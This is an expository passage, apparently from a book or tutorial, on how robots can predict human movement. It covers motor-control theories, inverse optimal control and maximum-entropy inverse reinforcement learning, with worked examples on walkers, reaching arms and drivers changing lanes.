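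In 1998, Christopher Harris and Daniel Wolpert proposed that people move smoothly as a by-product of trying to be accurate. The signals that drive muscles are noisy, and the standard deviation of the noise grows in proportion to the signal. Abrupt movements need large signals, so they land less accurately. *Inverse Optimal Control Adapted to the Noise Characteristics* (Schultheis, Straub and Rothkopf, 2021) describes the person in Harris and Wolpert's model as minimising how widely her movements scatter around the target.

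The same assumption explains why people are less accurate when they hurry. If the hand is modelled as a mass sliding without friction, with fresh noise at every instant, covering the same distance in half the time takes four times the force and so produces four times the noise. But the noise has less time to act, so the scatter at the end of the movement grows only by a factor of √2, about 40 per cent.

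Harris and Wolpert's person fixes her commands in advance and doesn't correct them on the way. Emanuel Todorov and Michael Jordan added feedback in 2002. In the version of their theory that Schultheis and colleagues use, the person minimises

J = E[ Σ (xᵀQx + uᵀRu) ]

where x is the state of the hand relative to the target, u is the motor command, and the sum runs over time steps. The matrix Q sets the penalty for errors and R the penalty for effort. At each moment the best command is u = −Lx̃, where x̃ is the person's current estimate of the state and L is a matrix computed from the costs and the noise.

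This cost doesn't include a desired path, so the person corrects a disturbance only if it interferes with the goal. Suppose someone reaches for a long handrail and a passer-by nudges her arm. She has to correct the nudge if it pushes her hand away from the rail, but not if it pushes her hand along the rail, because she will still grasp it. A robot that forecasts her reach should therefore assign a high probability to her hand landing on the rail, but spread that probability over many positions along it.

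### Working backwards to the cost

All three theories start with a cost function that a researcher has guessed. *Inverse optimal control*, a close relative of inverse reinforcement learning, infers the cost function from recorded movements instead. In 2010, Katja Mombaur and colleagues applied it to people walking across an empty space to a given position and facing direction. Their cost function combined the time taken, the accelerations forwards, sideways and in turning, and the angle between the way the walker faced and the direction of the goal. An inner computation found the best path for a given set of weights on these terms, and an outer one adjusted the weights until the computed paths resembled the recorded ones. They then used the fitted cost function to plan walking paths for a humanoid robot. Unlike the drone's model of a walker, theirs penalises abrupt turning, so it predicts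 a curved path where the shortest path would need a sharp change of direction.

The inferred cost also depends on what the researcher assumes about noise, so a researcher who misunderstands why movements vary can misjudge what the person wants. Schultheis and colleagues simulated reaches with known costs and noise that grew with the motor command, then tried to recover the costs. Their method had an average error of 0.027 on a logarithmic scale, compared with 1.766 for a standard method that ignored this kind of noise. Even when they gave the standard method the correct average amount of noise, its error was 0.702.

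According to the motor theories, forceful movements vary more, and people take this into account when they plan. This is a reason for caution in using the noisily rational model, where the chance of an error depends only on β and the differences between Q-values.

The simulations show that the method works when its assumptions hold, but there is much less evidence that living creatures satisfy them. For real movements, Schultheis and colleagues used the reaches of one rhesus monkey. They report that simulations with the inferred costs look convincingly like the monkey's reaches, but they don't compare the model with one in which the monkey isn't optimising.

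### What people do when the cost changes

If people really minimise a quantity such as energy use, then changing how much energy each movement takes should change how they move. Selinger, O'Connor and colleagues (2015) tested this in *Humans Can Continuously Optimize Energetic Cost during Walking*, using motorised braces that resisted knee bending. People normally walk close to the step frequency that uses least energy. On some days the braces resisted more at high step frequencies, which lowered the frequency that used least energy, and on other days they did the reverse. The treadmill ran at a constant 1.25 m/s, and the researchers measured energy use from the walkers' breath.

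For the first 12 minutes the walkers kept their usual step frequency, although a small adjustment would have saved energy. The researchers then made them try a wide range of frequencies for 15 minutes, partly in time to a metronome. When the walkers could choose again, they moved towards the new optimum, ending 5.7 per cent below their original frequency in one condition and 6.9 per cent above it in the other. This saved them 8 and 4 per cent of their energy respectively, and further adjustments would not have saved noticeably more. When a metronome pulled them away from the new frequency and then stopped, they returned within seconds, even where this meant pushing against more resistance from the braces, so they were not simply avoiding that resistance.

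De Rugy, Loeb and Carroll (2012), in *Muscle Coordination Is Habitual Rather than Optimal*, got a very different result with the wrist. Volunteers moved a cursor to 16 targets by pressing against a fixed handle. Sensors recorded the activity of five wrist muscles, and a computer could use these signals to move the cursor. The researchers then in effect disconnected one muscle, so that its activity no longer moved the cursor. Someone who minimises effort should stop using that muscle. The volunteers instead used it nearly three times as much as before, and were still doing so after 768 attempts. They had kept their old combination of muscles and pressed harder and in different directions.

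The cursor might have misled the volunteers, since it no longer matched what they felt in their wrists. So in another experiment, the researchers weakened a real muscle by stretching it while they stimulated it electrically. A model that minimised effort predicted that volunteers would use this muscle 1.17 times as much as before, but they used it 1.80 times as much. Scaling up the old pattern accounted for 87 per cent of the variation in muscle activity after the damage, while the changes predicted by the effort model accounted for 6 per cent.

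The experiments conflict less than their titles suggest. Nobody in either experiment switched unprompted to the option that took less effort. The walkers switched only after the researchers made them try other step frequencies. The wrist volunteers practised for up to two hours but never had to try other combinations of muscles. Wong, Selinger and Donelan (2019), in *Is natural variability in gait sufficient to initiate spontaneous energy optimization*, likewise say that optimisation on a treadmill usually requires experience of the new energy demands. People may well find efficient movements through practice, store them, and go on using them until something makes them try an alternative.

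The experiments also look at different levels of the body. Step frequency is a single number that a walker can easily vary, while a wrist movement involves several muscles that people have never controlled one by one. *Neuromuscular control*, a 2023 review, finds the same split in the wider literature, where effort-based costs predict several features of how people reach and walk but often fail to predict how muscles share the load. This split suits a robot, which needs to know where a person's hand will be but not which muscles moved it. The volunteers in the wrist experiment still got the cursor to its targets.

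### Can anyone fail to be optimal?

The claim that people minimise *some* cost function is untestable on its own, because every recorded path minimises at least one, such as the squared distance from that path. A cost of zero everywhere also works, since it makes every path equally good. The noisily rational model is even harder to refute, because with β = 0 it fits a person who wanders at random.

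Researchers can choose from many plausible cost functions. *The reserve of joint torque determines movement coordination* (2021), a study of seated reaching, lists mechanical cost, muscular effort, metabolic energy, comfort and various mixtures, and finds no consensus on what to include. Researchers have the most freedom to choose when they take optimality for granted. *An inverse optimization approach to understand human acquisition of kinematic coordination* (2020) assumes that the nervous system searches for optimal solutions in two-handed tasks, and interprets the different cost weights it infers for novices and experts as differences in skill. This may be a good way to describe skill, but no set of weights could have counted against the assumption of optimality. De Rugy and colleagues make the general point that data used to infer a cost function cannot also test whether people are optimal.

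The claim becomes testable once a researcher fixes the cost, changes the situation and predicts what people will do next. Selinger's group measured the cost from the walkers' breath, so they could not adjust it to fit the walkers' behaviour. De Rugy's group altered the muscles and also tested a rival prediction, that people would scale up their old pattern. The rival prediction was far more accurate. Testing a rival is important because a model can predict well for reasons unrelated to optimisation, as the rule of thumb did in the first alien task.

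In *Increasing the gradient of energetic cost does not initiate adaptation*, Simha, Wong and colleagues (2021) made the energy cost change more steeply with the way people walked, but this did not prompt them to adapt. The result is evidence against one explanation for why walkers fail to minimise energy, which is that they do so as far as they can tell, but the savings are too slight to notice amid the natural variation in their steps. If that were right, larger savings should prompt people to adapt. Optimality can still be defended in other ways, such as by assuming a cost of experimenting with one's gait, but each such explanation needs to predict something new to be worth accepting.

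A robot designer only needs to test whether one particular reward, with its parameters already set, predicts people's movements in new places better than a simple alternative does.

### A reaching arm, a walker and a driver

The case for a cost-based forecast is strongest for a reaching arm. Suppose someone reaches 30 cm for a cup. Halfway through the movement, her hand is moving at nearly twice its average speed, so a constant-velocity forecast puts it 13 cm beyond the cup by the time the reach ends. The minimum-jerk formula predicts that the hand will slow down and stop at the cup, but it requires the target object and the duration of the reach, which the robot must be given or estimate.

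For a walker, the evidence supports rewards that favour short, smooth and low-effort routes, at least in familiar conditions, but it doesn't establish exact weights. Selinger's result is little help in predicting position, because on a treadmill at constant speed a change in step frequency changes step length but not walking speed. It also concerns steady walking, whereas someone taking steps of the length those walkers took would cross the drone's room in about five. The delay before the walkers adapted may be more useful to a designer. If a person has just picked up a heavy box or put on a stiff boot, the robot's model should allow for old habits to persist for some time, even if a different way of walking would now take less effort.

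These experiments are least useful for modelling drivers. Turning a steering wheel takes so little effort that theories of muscular effort can hardly explain why a driver changes lanes. The rewards that roboticists attribute to her, for things like speed and distance from other cars, need support from data on driving. The observer studies are relevant to how she interprets the traffic around her. If she interprets a car's movements as people interpreted the aliens', she will take an unexplained swerve by a self-driving car as a sign that it is heading somewhere else.

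## What goes into a human reward function?

The rewards that roboticists attribute to drivers, walkers and reaching arms are usually weighted sums of *features*, quantities that a robot can measure or compute, such as a car's speed or its distance from the edge of the road:

R(x, u) = θ₁φ₁(x, u) + θ₂φ₂(x, u) + … + θₙφₙ(x, u)

Each φ (phi) is a feature and each θ is its weight. Designers choose the features, and a learning algorithm usually sets the weights to fit demonstrations. The modelled person seeks out more of the features with positive weights and avoids those with negative weights.

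### A reward for motorway driving

Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2021), in *A human factors approach to validating driver models for interaction-aware automated vehicles*, used a reward with four features, adapted from an earlier planner by Dorsa Sadigh, Anca Dragan and colleagues. Here x is the car's position along the road, y its position across the road, and v its speed:

| Feature | Formula | Sensible weight |
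|---|---|---|
| Speed | (v − v_d)² | Negative |
| Lane centre | exp(−c(y − y_lc)²) | Positive |
| Road edge | exp(−c(y − y_rb)²) | Negative |
| Closeness to another car | exp(−(x − x_o)²/2σ_x² − (y − y_o)²/2σ_y²) / (2πσ_xσ_y) | Negative |

The driver's desired speed is v_d, which Siebinga and colleagues set to the highest speed in her recording. The lane centre is at y_lc, the road boundary at y_rb and the other car at (x_o, y_o). The constants c, σ_x and σ_y set the widths of the curves.

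The reward is linear in its weights, but the features can be nonlinear. The lane feature is 1 at the centre of the lane and falls along a bell curve to either side. With c = 0.14, one of the values that worked best, it is still 0.57 at the markings of a 4 m wide lane. The last feature is a two-dimensional Gaussian centred on the other car and stretched along the road. With σ_x = 15 m and σ_y = 1.4 m, a car 30 m ahead in the same lane contributes 14 per cent of the maximum, while a car directly alongside in the next lane contributes less than 2 per cent.

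Designers also differ in how they reward speed. In *On the Utility of Model Learning in HRI* (Swamy, Schulz and colleagues, 2019), the simulated driver has no desired speed. Her reward includes forward progress, with steep penalties for accelerating or turning too sharply, so she speeds up until some other penalty outweighs the gain. The driver in Siebinga and colleagues' model has a desired speed, and dislikes going 5 m/s above it exactly as much as going 5 m/s below it.

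For walkers, typical features are the distance to a goal, the time taken, and the accelerations and turning that Mombaur's group used. The surroundings can matter too. *Hyperbolic Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rusu, Praturu et al., 2026) models visitors to a ceramics gallery using their distance to each of 13 exhibits and their position in the room. For a reaching arm, motor control research suggests jerk, effort and the distance between hand and target. A designer might add closeness to obstacles. Rewards for robot arms are similar. *Guided Cost Learning* (Finn, Levine and Abbeel, 2016) uses the gripper's position and velocity relative to its target, plus a penalty on motor torque.

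### A decision to change lane

Suppose a driver wants to travel at 30 m/s (108 km/h) but is stuck behind a lorry going 25 m/s. If her reward function gives squared speed deviation a weight of −0.1, the penalty for staying in her lane is 0.1 × 5² = 2.5. Changing lane would let her reach 30 m/s, with a penalty of 1.8 for crossing the lane marking and coming close to other cars. The model predicts that she will change lane because that penalty is smaller. With half the speed weight, the penalty for staying is only 1.25, so the model predicts that she will stay. The prediction switches at a weight of −0.072.

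The noisily rational model's predictions are less abrupt. At β = 1, the first driver changes lane with probability 0.67 and the second with probability 0.37. Because the deviation is squared, small delays hardly count. Behind a lorry at 28 m/s, the first driver's penalty for staying is only 0.4, and changing lane has the lower penalty only if the lorry is slower than about 25.8 m/s.

It is hard to judge a feature's importance from its weight without knowing the feature's scale. With the widths given above, the closeness feature never exceeds 0.008. Even with a weight of −100, driving straight through another car would lower the reward by less than 0.8 at the worst moment, whereas being stuck behind the lorry lowers the first driver's reward by 2.5.

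### What happens when a feature is missing

If two situations have the same feature values, a weighted sum gives them the same reward, whatever the weights. The closeness feature depends only on positions, so a car 15 m behind in the next lane counts the same whether it is matching the driver's speed or gaining on her at 10 m/s. Pulling out is much more dangerous in the second case. Siebinga and colleagues suggest replacing the closeness feature with one based on time to collision.

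Their reward also has no term for traffic rules. German drivers must return to the right-hand lane when it is free, and no weighting of speed, lanes, road edges and other cars can represent that rule. Siebinga and colleagues therefore left moves to the right out of their study.

A missing feature can also distort the weights of the features that are present. Suppose the driver stays behind the lorry because her exit is 500 m ahead. An algorithm without a feature for the exit can explain her choice only by giving speed less weight or penalising lane changes more. It may then wrongly predict that she will stay behind lorries on her other journeys. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review, notes that features inevitably leave out some of what mattered to the people who gave the demonstrations.

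### Adding courtesy

Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2018), in *Courteous Autonomous Cars*, tested what one extra feature adds. Their courtesy term measures how much a driver inconveniences someone else:

C_court = max(0, C_other − C_alt)

C_other is the cost to the other driver given what the first driver does, and C_alt is the lowest cost the other driver could have had in an alternative situation. Sun and colleagues consider three alternatives: the first car is absent, it does everything it can to help, or it carries on as before. The maximum means the first driver is penalised for making the other worse off but not rewarded for making them better off.

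In the lane-change example, suppose changing lane would make the driver behind brake and raise that driver's cost by 1. If the first driver gives courtesy a weight of 1, her cost of changing lane rises from 1.8 to 2.8. That is more than the 2.5 for staying, so she waits.

Sun and colleagues took 153 real lane changes on a Californian motorway, used 100 to learn the weights and kept 53 for testing. They fitted one cost function without the courtesy term and one with it. These are the learned weights, where a higher number means a stronger dislike:

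| Feature | Without courtesy | With courtesy |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from target lane | 1 | 1 |
| Squared deviation from speed limit | 20,800 | 196 |
| Jerk | 580 | 67,000 |
| Steering rate | 391 | 236 |
| Closeness to other cars | 4.37 | 6.53 |
| Courtesy | not included | 98,900 |

On the 53 test lane changes, the paths planned with the courtesy term were closer to the real ones, by average distance, than those planned without it. Sun and colleagues plot these errors but don't state the averages. The test cases matter here because, as they acknowledge, an extra feature nearly always improves the fit to the training data.

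The result supports including some measure of the effect on the driver behind, but it doesn't show that people are courteous. The cost function's safety feature uses only distances, so, like the Gaussian, it ignores closing speeds. A purely selfish driver who leaves a larger gap to avoid being hit from behind would therefore appear courteous under this model.

Adding courtesy changed the other weights, cutting the weight on speed by a factor of about 100 and raising the weight on jerk by about as much. A reader of the first column alone would conclude that drivers care much more about speed than smoothness, while the second column suggests the reverse. So a weight describes a driver's preferences only in combination with the other features on the list.

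### Features that interact

In a weighted sum, each feature contributes separately. A designer who thinks that a narrow gap bothers drivers less when they are in a hurry has to add another feature, such as the product of the two. Song (2026), in *Game-Theoretic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Modeling Competitive Human Driving*, built up a model of motorway cut-ins this way. The simplest version had 10 features. The next added six yes-or-no features, such as whether the situation was dangerous, and three interaction terms. A third version included averages and trends over the preceding half-second or so.

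The best precision among these models was 51.0 per cent, so about half of the cut-ins they predicted took place. The best recall, the share of real cut-ins they predicted, was 49.0 per cent. The detailed instantaneous features helped precision most, and the features describing recent history helped recall most. A rival model with a preset form of utility, designed for lane changes in general, had a precision of 4.4 per cent, which is worse than guessing because 21.5 per cent of the cases were cut-ins. Song also reports an overall accuracy above 75 per cent, which is unimpressive because a model that always predicted "stay" would be right about 78.5 per cent of the time.

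### Neural-network rewards

A neural network can find such combinations without a designer listing them. Wulfmeier, Ondrúška and Posner (2015), in *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used a network that takes the feature values of a state and outputs a single number, the reward. The layers in between consist of simple units, each of which applies a nonlinear function to a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs. Without these layers, the network reduces to the ordinary linear reward.

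Wulfmeier and colleagues illustrated the difference with an artificial grid of randomly coloured red and blue squares. The features of a square are the colours of the nine squares in the three-by-three block around it. Its reward is positive if exactly four of the nine are blue, negative if exactly five are, and zero otherwise. A linear reward adds a fixed amount for each blue square, depending on its place in the block, so the average reward over all arrangements with the same number of blue squares changes linearly with that number. This average cannot be zero at three, positive at four, negative at five and zero again at six. The network learned the pattern accurately from 128 simulated demonstrations. A linear model could also have done so with the features "exactly four blue" and "exactly five blue", but the designer would have needed to know the rule in advance to supply them.

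A network can also take rawer inputs. *Watch This* (2016) used the method to plan paths through urban environments from sensor measurements, and *Learning Implicit Social Navigation Behavior using Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) predicts a map of rewards from images and people's recent movements.

This flexibility requires more data. On a simpler grid, Wulfmeier and colleagues' network needed more demonstrations than a rival nonlinear method to do equally well, and more still when it had to compute distances itself. For this reason, Wigness, Rogers and Navarro-Serment (2019) kept to a linear reward in *Robot navigation from human demonstration*. They were training ground robots for disaster areas, where people have little time to give demonstrations. Their features were maps of obstacles, grass and road.

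A neural network is also harder to interpret. Rusu and colleagues' linear model of gallery visitors has 15 weights, one for each exhibit and each coordinate, while the network they compared it with has 1,601 parameters, few of which mean anything individually. A designer can still plot the rewards a network assigns to different places, but this shows its behaviour only in the cases she thinks to plot.

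Networks can also be unreliable outside their training data. Finn and colleagues taught a robot arm to pour almonds into a cup, using 25 to 30 demonstrations in which a person moved the arm by hand. The robot never succeeded with a simpler cost function on the same inputs. With a neural network, it succeeded 84.7 per cent of the time when it kept adjusting the cost while practising with the cup in a new position, but only 34 per cent of the time when it reused the learned cost unchanged. In an easier task, placing a plate in a rack, reusing the learned cost worked every time.

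Finn and colleagues were teaching a robot to act, and did not test forecasts of people. However, a robot that predicts a stranger's movements in a new room has to reuse its reward in the same way, so the 34 per cent is the more relevant warning. They also still had to make assumptions when using a network. To stop it from overfitting, they penalised costs that changed abruptly during a movement or failed to fall steadily towards the end, which amounts to assuming that the demonstrator makes steady progress towards a goal.

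### Learning features separately

A compromise is to learn the missing features one at a time and keep the weighted sum. In Bobu and Tomlin (2020), *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, when a robot's existing features cannot account for a person's correction, it asks her to teach it the missing one. She guides the arm from where the feature is strong to where it is weak. For closeness to a laptop, she might start above the laptop and move away. The robot learns a function that decreases along such paths, then adds it to the reward. This took less data than learning a whole neural reward from demonstrations, and the result generalised better. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022) extended the approach to other ways of learning a reward. The approach suits a robot learning its own task from a willing teacher, but not one modelling a passing pedestrian, whom it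 cannot ask to teach it features.

Some recent designs give the reward function a better description of the scene. *GoIRL* (2025), which predicts vehicle paths, replaces the usual top-down images with features from a graph of the lanes and their connections.

Rusu and colleagues instead change how the features combine. Their reward is −½d², where d is the distance between the current features φ and a learned list of parameters θ. With ordinary distance, this is a sum of separate terms, one per feature. They use distance in hyperbolic space, a curved space in which volume grows exponentially with radius:

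d = arcosh( √(1 + ‖φ‖²) · √(1 + ‖θ‖²) − φ·θ )

The model combines all the features in a single nonlinear function, so the effect of approaching one exhibit depends on how close the visitor is to the others. It has no more parameters than the linear model.

Rusu and colleagues trained the models on 18 recorded gallery visits. A more strongly curved version of the hyperbolic model, with the same 15 parameters, had the lowest prediction errors, ahead of the linear and neural rewards. The neural network could have represented interactions between exhibits, but Rusu and colleagues found none when they examined its fitted reward for a pair of exhibits. In the hyperbolic models, interactions tended to be stronger between exhibits that the same visitors approached. The test set had only four visits, so the ranking of the models could easily change with more data, but the study shows why a flexible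 reward function is of little use without enough examples.

### One reward for everyone?

People differ, and a single set of weights describes an average person. Suppose half of all drivers have the speed weight of −0.1 from the lane-change example and half have −0.05. At β = 1, about 52 per cent of all drivers will change lane. A single reward with the average weight, −0.075, also gives 52 per cent, but each driver's probability is either 67 or 37 per cent.

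At the other extreme, a designer can fit a separate reward to each person, as Siebinga and colleagues did for each recorded lane change. This can capture any differences between people that the features can express, but each reward is fitted to very little data, and the robot has no reward for someone it hasn't met before.

A distribution over rewards lies between the two. In the example, the robot starts by giving each type of driver a probability of 50 per cent. If it sees the driver change lanes in this situation, the probability that she has the higher speed weight rises to 65 per cent, and the predicted probability that she will change lanes next time rises from 52 to 56 per cent.

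*Expressing Diverse Human Driving Behavior with Probabilistic Rewards and Online Inference* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2020) compared several ways of assigning rewards to drivers, using 270 drives through roundabouts, 210 for training and 60 for testing. The reward features were acceleration, jerk and deviation from a desired speed. Using one reward for everyone gave an average error of 9.91 m. Sorting the drivers into three groups by their features, with a reward for each group, reduced the error to 8.67 m. The third method fitted a reward to every training drive. For a new driver, it used the start of the drive to find the 19 most similar training drives, then averaged their reward weights, giving more influence to the closest matches. Its error was 6.46 m.

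That is a reduction of about a third, although the remaining error is longer than a typical car. The figure may also slightly overstate the improvement, since Sun and colleagues report the result for 19 neighbours, the number that worked best. With simulated drivers, a single neighbour worked best. Real recordings are noisy and sparse, so averaging over more people helped even though it blurred the differences between them.

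Another way to cope with limited data is to let people differ in only one respect. *SocialTraj* (2025) describes each driver by a single angle, her "social value orientation", which represents how she weighs her own interests against those of others. A robot can estimate this one number from a short stretch of driving more easily than a full set of weights. But it will then attribute every difference between drivers to how much they care about others, even when one is driving differently because she is late for work.

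## How is the reward learned from demonstrations?

In inverse reinforcement learning, designers look for the reward weights that would explain people's recorded behaviour. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) describes this as finding out why an expert acts, whereas ordinary imitation only reproduces how the expert acts.

Suppose ten people cross a station hall where a group of tourists is standing. They can take three paths:

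| Path | Time | Closeness to the tourists | Walkers who took it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 s | 2 | 2 |
| B | 5 s | 1 | 7 |
| C | 7 s | 0 | 1 |

The designers assume that people dislike delay and dislike brushing past strangers, so the reward of a path is

R = −θ₁ × time − θ₂ × closeness

The problem is to find θ₁ and θ₂ from the last column.

### Why behaviour does not settle the reward

The problem is *ill-posed*, meaning that it has many solutions. According to *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell were the first to notice how bad some of them are. Weights of zero, for example, make all three paths optimal. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Ng and Russell characterised all the rewards that make a given policy optimal.

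Under the noisily rational model, a zero reward fits the demonstrations poorly, because it gives each path a probability of one third when seven out of ten people chose B. But the model still can't separate the scale of the weights from β. Weights of 3.2 and 4.45 with β = 1 give the same probabilities as weights of 0.32 and 0.445 with β = 10, so recording more walkers would not help. Roboticists, like economists, therefore usually fix β at 1.

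Demonstrations can also fail to reveal differences between rewards that cancel out over a journey. Suppose one reward function gives people a point for entering a corridor and takes a point away when they leave. These add up to zero for anyone whose journey starts and ends outside the corridor, so recordings of such journeys can never show the difference. The points would affect only a choice between a destination inside the corridor and one outside.

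This ambiguity does no harm while the robot stays in the setting where the demonstrations were recorded, since the competing rewards give identical forecasts there, but it can do harm elsewhere. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch proved in 2021 that, for noisy choosers of this sort, demonstrations in sufficiently different environments determine the reward up to a constant. Demonstrations under two different discount factors do too, but recording people in several buildings is more practical because a designer can't set a pedestrian's discount factor. *Offline Inverse RL* explains that some theorists now compute the *feasible set*, which contains every reward compatible with the demonstrations, and leave the choice of reward for later.

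### Matching features

*Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) presents an algorithm that does not need the true weights. The ten walkers take 5.0 seconds on average and have an average closeness of 1.1, so their average reward is −5.0θ₁ − 1.1θ₂. Any behaviour with the same two averages earns the same average reward, whatever θ₁ and θ₂ are. The algorithm therefore looks for behaviour that matches the expert's average features. It may never recover the expert's reward function, but the behaviour it finds earns nearly as much reward under that function as the expert's does.

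That guarantee is good for a robot doing a job but weak for one predicting people. Suppose the designers had used time as the only feature. The average time is 5.0 seconds if everyone takes path B, and also if two thirds take A and one third take C. Both patterns earn the same reward, but a drone that relied on the second would predict that path B is empty.

### The maximum-entropy solution

In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) kept the matching requirement and chose, from the patterns that satisfy it, the one with the highest *entropy*, meaning the most evenly spread. With time as the only feature, this gives 43.6 per cent for A, 34.6 for B and 21.8 for C. Any other pattern with the same average time would favour some path more than that average requires.

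The general solution takes a few lines. Let f(ξ) be the list of feature totals along path ξ, and f̃ the average of these lists over the demonstrations. The task is to choose probabilities p(ξ) that maximise

−Σ p(ξ) ln p(ξ)

subject to Σ p(ξ) f(ξ) = f̃ and Σ p(ξ) = 1. The standard method attaches a multiplier to each constraint, here θ for the features and λ for the total probability. Setting the derivative with respect to each p(ξ) to zero gives

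−ln p(ξ) − 1 + θ·f(ξ) + λ = 0

and therefore

p(ξ) = exp(θ·f(ξ)) / Z(θ), with Z(θ) = Σ exp(θ·f(ξ))

This is the noisily rational formula applied to whole paths, with the multipliers as reward weights. Unlike Luce's and McFadden's derivations, this one assumes nothing about how people choose, so it isn't evidence that people choose this way.

To find θ, take the average log-probability of the demonstrations:

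ℓ(θ) = θ·f̃ − ln Z(θ)

The derivative of ln Z is Σ f(ξ) exp(θ·f(ξ)) / Z, which is just the average of the features under the model. So

∇ℓ(θ) = f̃ − E_θ[f]

The gradient is the observed feature totals minus the expected ones. A feature's weight therefore goes up if people show more of it than the model predicts, and down if they show less. Learning stops when the observed and expected totals match, which was the original constraint. Any local maximum of the function ℓ is also a global maximum, because its matrix of second derivatives is minus the covariance matrix of the features. Following the gradient in small enough steps therefore leads towards the best fit from any starting point.

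Researchers still use this likelihood. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) gives it in the same form. Rusu and colleagues used it to fit their rewards for gallery visitors, partly because it does not require the people in the recordings to have acted optimally.

### Fitting the ten walkers

In the station hall, the two features are minus the time and minus the closeness, so a positive weight means that walkers dislike the quantity. Both weights start at zero, so each path has a probability of one third. The model's average time is then 5.33 seconds and its average closeness is 1.0, while the walkers' averages are 5.0 and 1.1. The gradient is −5.0 + 5.33 = +0.33 for the time weight θ₁ and −1.1 + 1.0 = −0.10 for the closeness weight θ₂.

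The first step therefore moves θ₂ the wrong way, as if people liked walking close to tourists. This happens because C, the path that avoids the tourists, is also the slowest. The model has not yet learned that people dislike delay, so it predicts that a third of them will take C, and by comparison the real walkers seem drawn to the crowd.

After one step of size 1, the weights are 0.33 and −0.10, and the model assigns 51 per cent of walkers to A, 33 to B and 15 to C. Its average closeness is now 1.36, well above the observed 1.1, so the gradient for θ₂ becomes +0.26 and the second step corrects the mistake by making θ₂ positive. Further steps lead to θ₁ ≈ 3.20 and θ₂ ≈ 4.45.

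This example is small enough to check the answer by hand. The ratio of B's share to A's gives θ₂ − θ₁ = ln(7/2) ≈ 1.25, and the ratio of B's share to C's gives 2θ₁ − θ₂ = ln 7 ≈ 1.95. Adding the two equations gives θ₁ ≈ 3.20, so θ₂ ≈ 4.45. These weights make the ten observed choices about 19 times as probable as zero weights do, and they imply that people will accept 1.4 seconds of delay to reduce closeness by one point.

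The model now reproduces the three shares exactly, but this is not evidence for it, because two adjustable weights can fit almost any three shares. Testing the model requires a path that was not used to fit the weights. If the station opened a fourth path that took 5.5 seconds and had a closeness of 0.5, the model would predict that 57 per cent of people would use it, and a count could prove that prediction wrong.

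Ten walkers are also too few for a reliable fit. If the one person on path C had taken B instead, there would be no best fit, because the likelihood would keep rising as both weights grew without limit. Practical algorithms usually prevent this by penalising large weights.

### From three paths to a city

With twenty junctions in a row and two ways on from each, there are already more than a million routes, so a computer can't find the expected features by listing them all. Ziebart and colleagues use two passes instead. The backward pass starts at the destination and computes, for each junction, the sum of exp(reward) over all routes from there to the destination. The ratios between these sums give the probability of each turn. The forward pass starts at the origin and uses those probabilities to compute the expected number of visits to each road, which gives the expected features.

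They tested the method on 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, whose cars recorded more than 100,000 miles of driving over 12 weeks. The road network had over 300,000 segments. The reward had 22 features, such as miles on each type of road and the number of hard left turns. After training on a fifth of the usable trips, the model received the start and end of each of 7,403 other trips and predicted the route:

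| Model | Distance shared with the real route | Routes at least 90% correct |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% |
| Maximum margin | 75.3% | 46.6% |
| Noisy choice at each junction | 77.7% | 50.8% |
| Maximum entropy | 78.8% | 53.0% |

The maximum-margin method searches for weights that make each demonstrated route score higher than every alternative by a clear margin, but no such weights exist when drivers are inconsistent. The differences between maximum entropy and the other models were statistically significant. The evidence comes from real drivers on trips that were not used to fit the model, but most of the accuracy comes from knowing the destination and assuming that drivers want to get there quickly. Learning the other preferences increased the distance shared by the predicted and actual routes by about six percentage points.

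The junction-by-junction model is the same kind of rule as the drone's, so it gives different probabilities from maximum entropy when routes overlap. If two of three equally good routes share their first stretch, the maximum-entropy model gives each route a probability of one third, while the junction model gives half to the separate route and a quarter to each of the others. Ziebart and colleagues regard the junction model's split as a flaw, partly because the same rule can give different probabilities for the journey back. But if the two overlapping routes are near-duplicates, like the red and blue buses, the junction model's split is better. On the Pittsburgh data, the geometric mean probability of the drivers' actual routes was nearly three times as high under the maximum-entropy model as under the junction model.

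The 2008 method handles random outcomes less well. Suppose a shortcut runs through a gate that is open half the time. Taking the shortcut earns 0 if the gate is open and −10 if it is shut, an average of −5, while the long way round earns −3. The method's approximation weights each complete outcome by exp(reward), so the open-gate outcome gets most of the weight and the shortcut gets a probability of 91 per cent, despite its worse average. A later version, *maximum causal entropy*, lets choices depend only on what the person could know at the time. It averages the shortcut's reward over both states of the gate before taking the exponential, which lowers the probability to 12 per cent. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) described this version as the most popular formulation of the problem. Its equations match Rust's model of the bus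 manager.

### Movement without a list of paths

People and cars move continuously, and dividing their movements into a grid soon becomes impractical. A car's position, heading and velocities make six variables, so with 100 values for each, the grid has a trillion cells. The only difficulty is computing Z, so most methods for continuous movement approximate it.

Levine and Koltun (2012), in *Continuous Inverse Optimal Control with Locally Optimal Examples*, look only at trajectories close to the demonstrated one. They approximate the total reward there by a quadratic function of the actions, which turns Z into the area under a bell curve, and that has a known formula. The log-probability of the demonstration becomes

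ℓ ≈ ½ gᵀH⁻¹g + ½ ln|−H| − (d/2) ln 2π

where g is the slope of the total reward at the demonstration, H is the matrix of its second derivatives and d is the number of action variables. Near a peak H is negative, so the first term is a penalty for any remaining slope. The second term favours sharp peaks. A good reward function therefore places the demonstration near the top of a steep hill.

For example, suppose people like to walk 1 m from a wall, with reward −θ(y − 1)² at distance y, and one person walks at 0.9 m. The slope there is 0.2θ and the second derivative is −2θ, so apart from a constant, ℓ = −0.01θ + ½ ln 2θ. This is largest at θ = 50, which corresponds to a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 cm. If a second person walks at 0.7 m, the best θ falls to 10 and the standard deviation rises to 22 cm.

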